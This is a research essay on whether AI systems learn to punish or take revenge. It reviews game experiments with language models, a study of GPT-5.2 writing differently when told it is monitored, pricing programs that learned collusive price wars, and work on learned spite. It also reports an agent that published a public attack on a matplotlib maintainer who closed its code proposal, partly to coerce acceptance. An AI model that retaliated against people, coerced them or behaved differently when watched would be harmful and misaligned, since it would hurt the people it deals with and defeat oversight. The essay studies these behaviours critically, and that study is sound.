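GPT-5.2 defected even against partners it had rated as likely to cooperate, so it was exploiting them and not defending itself. Claude never took advantage of the last round. Gemini's choices also depended on the partner's reputation. (De Melo and colleagues write that it always cooperated when the reputation was good, but their own counts give 26 times out of 30.)

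Gemini cooperated about equally with partners who showed cooperative or neutral expressions, and much less with those who showed competitive ones. A generous partner rarely exploits anyone who cooperates, so Gemini was probably reacting to partners who looked disappointed after both had cooperated, rather than partners who looked pleased after exploiting Gemini. People cooperated more with partners who showed cooperative expressions and made little distinction between the other two, so they seem to have responded more to friendly expressions than to unfriendly ones.

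None of this is evidence about whether models punish when punishment can no longer deter, because the generous partners had mostly done nothing wrong. The models generally defected against extortionate partners in the last round, but a player with no interest in punishing would do the same, because defecting against a partner who defects earns 3 points and cooperating earns 2. In games with a separate punishment option, people have kept paying to punish through the final round. A comparable test for models would let them spend points to reduce a partner's score after the final round.

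### Telling a model that someone is watching

The remaining cue is an audience. In the experiment by de Melo and colleagues, only the partner had a reputation, and nobody would learn how the model had behaved. The punishers studied by Liu and colleagues were also anonymous.

In *AI Knows When It's Being Watched*, Covas and Hidalgo Toledo (2026) varied what models were told about observers, but in a debate rather than a game. In each of 100 sessions, four copies of GPT-5.2 discussed whether AI is conscious. Depending on the prompt, the copies were told that human researchers were monitoring and evaluating the conversation, that an automated AI system was doing so, that nobody was, or that they had an audience of researchers who were not monitoring anything.

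The main measure was the increase in vocabulary variety between the first and last rounds. It was 24.9 percent when university researchers were supposedly monitoring, 22.2 percent when the observer was an AI system, 20.6 percent when nobody was watching, and 17.7 percent with the passive audience. After correction for multiple comparisons, only the highest and lowest figures differed significantly from each other. The study therefore didn't establish a difference between monitored and unmonitored conditions, or between human and automated observers, although Covas and Hidalgo Toledo draw conclusions about both. The clearest result is that messages for the passive audience were about 3 percent longer than the others.

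They report that a second run gave almost exactly the same averages, with three of the four conditions matching to the first decimal place. Individual sessions varied enough that two independent runs of 20 sessions would typically differ by a point or two, so such close agreement needs an explanation.

At most, then, a sentence about observers slightly changes how GPT-5.2 writes. The emotional tone of the messages didn't differ significantly between conditions, but a model debating consciousness has nobody to punish. Researchers are also the wrong audience for a test of deterrence, since they weren't going to play against the model afterwards.

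None of these experiments tested how an audience affects punishment, because none told a model that other players would learn whether it had punished someone. They also didn't test whether acknowledgment of a punishment matters, and they varied the prospect of future interaction only in a game where retaliation is profitable.

One simple game could fill all three gaps. A partner takes 4 of the model's 10 points, and the model can then give up 1 point to take 3 from him. Some versions of the prompt would vary the chance of meeting that partner again, while giving him no way to retaliate. Others would say that ten people will see the decision, and that they either will or won't later have a chance to take the model's points. If the model's punishment tracks deterrence, it should punish more when the observers could exploit it than when they couldn't. If it has only learned to look principled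 when someone is watching, both audiences should have the same effect. To test acknowledgment, the partner could respond to a first punishment by saying that he understands the reason for it, or by blaming bad luck, before the model decides whether to punish him again.

Researchers would need to choose the wording as carefully as the payoffs. Claude 3.5 Sonnet responded differently to two descriptions of a single round, which shows how easily an effect of wording can be mistaken for an effect of incentives, so each version should be tested in several paraphrases. A model told to maximise its score may punish in front of future opponents only because it has worked out that doing so will raise its score. To find out whether it tends to punish this way without that instruction, researchers would also have to run the game without giving it a goal.

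## Punishment by AI systems trained on reward and by deployed agents

An AI system could learn to punish in two ways. A language model can learn to do so by imitation, because the human writing it trains on is full of retaliation, and it can reproduce that behavior even if retaliating has never benefited it. A program trained by reinforcement learning tries out actions and repeats those that bring it more reward, so it can learn to punish if other agents treat it better afterward.

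If a model learns to punish by imitating people, it should copy the outward pattern of human revenge, including the parts that deter nobody. People often punish more in front of others, so the model should too, even when the onlookers can do nothing to it. It should also punish some strangers it will never meet again, and go easier on an offender who says he understands, because people in human writing usually do.

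A reward-trained agent should punish differently in front of an audience only if onlookers in its training later dealt with it and acted differently because of what they saw. It should punish more when it expects more encounters with the offender, provided that the number of remaining encounters varied in training and the agent could observe it. An acknowledgment from the offender should affect punishment only if it helps predict what the offender will do next. An agent that had always trained with the same partners might punish a stranger it would never meet again just as readily, which would parallel the mismatch hypothesis about humans.

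Many language models have been trained on both human text and reward, so their behaviour alone seldom shows which kind of training produced it. The effects of reward training are easier to study in programs that have never processed human text.

### Pricing programs that learned to punish

In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, an early and detailed example from economics, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) let two simple programs set prices for competing firms in a simulated market. Nobody told the programs to collude, and they could not communicate.

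The programs used a method called Q-learning. Each kept a table that estimated, for every situation and every price it could charge there, how much profit would follow in the long run. The situation was the pair of prices that the two firms had charged in the previous period. With 15 possible prices, there were 225 situations and 3,375 estimates. At first the programs chose prices at random, but as time went on they more often chose the price with the highest estimate. After each period, a program updated one estimate:

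new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit + δ × best estimate in the next situation)

The learning rate, α, was 0.15 in the main simulations. The discount factor, δ, which is the weight given to future profit, was 0.95. The last term allows a program to learn to punish. If responding to a rival's price cut with a low price tends to lead back to both firms charging high prices, the estimate for the low price goes up.

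After training, the firms' profits were about 85 percent of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level. But high prices don't prove that anyone is punishing price cuts. In an earlier simulation by Waltman and Kaymak, which Calvano and colleagues discuss, firms produced even less when they had no memory of past actions and so could not punish anyone, probably because the programs had failed to learn the best strategy.

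Calvano and colleagues therefore forced one trained program to cut its price for a single period and watched how the other responded. In a typical case, both programs had been charging 1.78, between the competitive price of about 1.47 and the monopoly price of about 1.92. The other program dropped its price to about 1.54 in the next period. Prices then climbed back gradually, in most cases within five to seven periods. The price war made the cut unprofitable more than 95 percent of the time, and in the typical case it lowered the first program's discounted profits by 3 to 4 percent.

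The response was about the same whether the cheater had cut its price to 1.74 or to 1.43. A retributive punisher should respond more mildly to the smaller offence. A flat penalty is enough to deter cheating as long as it exceeds the gain from the most tempting cut.

It is less clear that punishing was costly. A firm whose rival is charging less can win back customers by lowering its own price, so retaliating, like defecting in the prisoner's dilemma, may be profitable in itself. But after the small cut to 1.74 that started the price war, both programs went well below that price, to about 1.55.

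### When future profit counts for less

A discount factor of 0.95 is mathematically equivalent to a 95 percent chance that the market will last another period, so lowering it makes future profits count for less. As Calvano and colleagues lowered it, the profit gain fell smoothly, from over 80 percent to 16 percent at a discount factor of 0.35. The coarse set of prices alone could have produced a gain of nearly 12 percent. Programs without memory also made only modest gains.

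When the discount factor fell below 0.35, the gain rose slightly again, which the theory of repeated games does not predict. Calvano and colleagues attribute this to a side effect of the discount factor on learning. The effective weight of new information is roughly α × (1 − δ), which is 0.0075 at a discount factor of 0.95 and 0.0975 at 0.35, so the less patient programs overwrote their earlier learning about thirteen times as fast.

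So punishment kept prices high mainly when the programs gave weight to future profits, as we would expect from the deterrence account. But this comparison only covers profits. To show that punishment itself is calibrated, we would want to compare how programs with different discount factors respond to the same price cut.

Unlike a person who learns that this is the last round, these programs could not adjust their punishment to how long the market would last. The discount factor was fixed throughout training, and a program could observe only the last two prices, so one trained at 0.95 would start a price war even if the market were about to close. Its punishment would be calibrated to its training environment rather than the current encounter, much as people's is under the mismatch hypothesis.

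Adding competitors lowered the profit gain to 64 percent with three firms and 56 percent with four, and the price wars tended to become longer and harsher. Every firm that sees a price cut also loses customers to it, so this isn't an audience effect in the usual sense.

With medium settings, the programs took an average of 850,000 periods to settle on their strategies, or about 97 years if prices change once an hour, although they began raising prices much earlier. Each program learned against a single opponent, and the details of the strategies varied from pair to pair, so a program might punish a new rival for prices that the rival's previous opponent would not have punished.

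### Learning to enforce a rule

Punishment can help a group of learning agents by teaching them which actions are harmful, a benefit that has little to do with protecting the punisher. Köster, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2020), in *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement*, trained agents in a foraging game where some berries were poisonous. The poison took effect only after a delay, so agents had trouble working out which berry had harmed them. They did better when eating the poisonous berries was taboo and others punished them for it, because the punishment helped them connect the berry with a bad result.

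Köster and colleagues then made a harmless berry taboo too. With both taboos, agents learned to punish violations and to obey the taboos faster and more reliably, and did better in the middle stages of learning. One plausible reason is that the second taboo gave them more practice at punishing.

The punishment for eating the harmless berry helps agents learn to enforce the other rule, but an observer who saw only that punishment would probably call it pointless, because it deters an act that hurts nobody. So training on reward doesn't guarantee that an agent will punish only when punishment prevents harm.

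The result is less informative about why an individual agent would punish. If the game awards points for punishing a violator, agents will learn to do it for the points. To show that agents punish because it changes what others do, researchers would have to deduct points for punishing and let the punisher benefit only through the offenders' later behaviour.

### How a useful punishment could become spite

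An agent that learns to punish because punishing increases its reward may not end up wanting what the punishment achieves. *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* (Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) considers how an AI system might come to want to harm others as an end in itself. It defines spite as an intrinsic motivation to frustrate other agents' preferences, at least under some conditions. Vengefulness is spite toward those who seem to have done wrong, and it differs from punishing as a means to some other end.

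They describe four ways training could produce it. Other agents could give in to a system with a vengeful goal because they believe it will accept heavy losses in a conflict. Harming others could directly raise a system's score. A system could copy people who retaliate even when retaliating doesn't benefit them. Or a tendency that was useful in training could generalise badly.

The first is the deterrence account of human revenge, with machine learning in place of evolution. It depends on other players being able to observe a preference for revenge. Macé and colleagues note that, in formal models, selection does not favour such preferences when others cannot observe them.

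Training can also favour punishment that deters nothing. If two agents compete and the developers keep whichever finishes with more points, an agent that gives up 1 point to make the other lose 3 gains 2 points relative to it. This is true even if the other agent did nothing wrong and will never change its behaviour. Such selection would favour something closer to envy than to revenge. Macé and colleagues suggest scoring agents on their absolute results instead.

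They also explain why learned punishment might be far too harsh. If a threat always works, no agent has to carry it out, so training never penalises an agent for making it excessive. Their example is a pair of agents who cooperate because each would respond to a single defection by defecting for good. By contrast, Calvano and colleagues never saw the pricing programs retaliate permanently. They explain that random experimentation kept causing accidental price cuts, which would eventually have trapped both firms in a price war if retaliation were permanent, so the programs learned punishments that ended. How often agents have to carry out a threat during training may therefore affect how severe it becomes.

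Macé and colleagues add that an intrinsic wish to harm defectors may be simpler for a system to learn than a policy of working out which punishments are worthwhile. If so, training on reward could produce a motive that looks retributive, as natural selection may have done in people. None of this is experimental evidence. Macé and colleagues are not confident that anyone could reduce spite in a system whose goals had already gone wrong, and they call for tests that distinguish spite from justified punishment.

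### An agent that attacked a maintainer

One case from outside the laboratory looks a lot like revenge. In February 2026 an AI agent called MJ Rathbun proposed a change to matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts, and claimed that it made one operation 36 percent faster. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, closed the proposal without a technical review. He explains in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that matplotlib requires a human in the loop for new code and that he had set this task aside for beginners.

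The agent published a blog post attacking Shambaugh and linked to it under the closed proposal. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) described the same sequence at the time. In its own log of the episode, *Two Hours of War*, the agent used the heading "Counterattack" (Rathbun, 2026). It had searched Shambaugh's past contributions, found that the project had accepted a 25 percent speedup from him, and accused him of hypocrisy. It noted that the post was now "a permanent public record" and planned to monitor whether he responded or doubled down.

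All the cues that favour deterrent revenge were present. The post was public, the agent intended to go on contributing, and it made sure Shambaugh knew why he was being attacked. The case therefore can't show which of these cues mattered, or whether any did. The agent's operator had told it to blog frequently about its work, so it might have published the post even if it wasn't responding to an audience. The attack was also an attempt to get the code accepted, which makes it partly coercion.

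It is also uncertain who was responsible. The operator came forward anonymously and said they had not ordered the attack or read the post beforehand. Shambaugh estimates a 75 percent chance that the agent acted on its own, a 20 percent chance that the operator directed it, and a 5 percent chance that a human was posing as an AI. As evidence that the agent acted on its own, he cites that it was active for 59 hours straight, produced text too fast for a person to have written it, and later apologised and attacked nobody else. But he has no logs of what happened between the operator and the agent.

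Even if the agent acted alone, its instructions strongly influenced its behavior. Its personality file described it as a "scientific programming God" and included instructions not to stand down or let anyone intimidate it, but also not to be an asshole. The operator may have written the combative lines, or the agent may have added them, since it could edit the file. The operator also switched between models from several companies, so we can't tell which model the disposition would belong to.

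A disposition is a tendency to act in a certain way on many similar occasions, and here there is only one. One retaliation among ten agents that had received a similar rejection would be a serious problem, but one among a hundred thousand might be a fluke caused by an odd set of instructions. Nobody knows how many agents have been rejected this way, and the rejections they accept quietly go unreported. The talk of war and counterattack in the log is also weak evidence of a disposition, because a language model can pick up that style from the many angry posts people have written about software projects.

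### A test that would separate the explanations

Shambaugh published the personality file, so researchers could recreate the case on a simulated website, have someone reject the agent's work, and repeat this hundreds of times with different facts. They would have better control over the payoffs in the game proposed in the previous section, in which an agent can give up 1 point to punish a partner who has wronged it.

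To test the cues together, the researchers would independently vary whether the agent's future partners see the punishment, whether the agent will meet the offender again, and whether the offender learns that his loss was a punishment. The offender would be unable to strike back, and would have nothing to offer the agent except to stop harming it.

The inequality from the section on models gives the value of punishing in each version. Suppose the agent would lose 4 points from each later wrong. If the offender returns, he has five more chances to harm the agent, and a punishment he understands makes him 20 percentage points less likely to take each one. Punishing him is then worth 5 × 0.2 × 4 = 4 points. If four future partners are watching, each has one chance to harm the agent, and the punishment makes each of them 10 percentage points less likely to take it. Punishing is then worth 4 ×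 0.1 × 4 = 1.6 points.

| Future partners see it | Agent meets the offender again | Offender knows he was punished | Net value of punishing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 4.6 |
| Yes | Yes | No | 0.6 |
| Yes | No | Yes | 0.6 |
| Yes | No | No | 0.6 |
| No | Yes | Yes | 3.0 |
| No | Yes | No | −1.0 |
| No | No | Yes | −1.0 |
| No | No | No | −1.0 |

An agent whose punishment is calibrated to deter should punish most in the first row, often in the fifth, less in the three rows worth 0.6, and hardly at all in the last three. The most telling prediction is that, in private, informing the offender should matter a great deal, but only if he is coming back.

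If the agent punishes only to make offenders suffer, it should punish about equally in all eight versions. If it punishes to convey blame, it should punish more whenever the offender will know, even when the two will never meet again. An agent that imitates people should also punish more in front of mere spectators, so the experiment needs a version with them, and it should still punish sometimes in the last row. A generally spiteful agent would harm partners who had done nothing, even at a loss to itself, so the experiment also needs a version in which the partner behaves well.

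A fixed habit would be harder to tell from a wish for retribution, because both predict equal punishment everywhere. To separate them, researchers would have to control the training. They could take copies of one model and train some in games where punished partners behave better, some in games where punishment changes nothing, and some in no games at all. If the tendency to punish comes from imitation, the copies trained in no games should already show it. If it comes from reward, it should grow in the first group and fade in the second. Some of the first group should train with all three facts varying from game to game, so that they have a chance to learn when punishment is useless. Others should lack that chance, training only with permanent partners who always know why they have lost points.

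The researchers would need about 400 runs of each version to detect a difference between punishing 40 percent and 50 percent of the time. They would also have to repeat the training several times, because repeating the game with one trained copy would measure only that copy. The pricing programs started from the same rules and settled on different strategies, which shows that two agents can differ after identical training.
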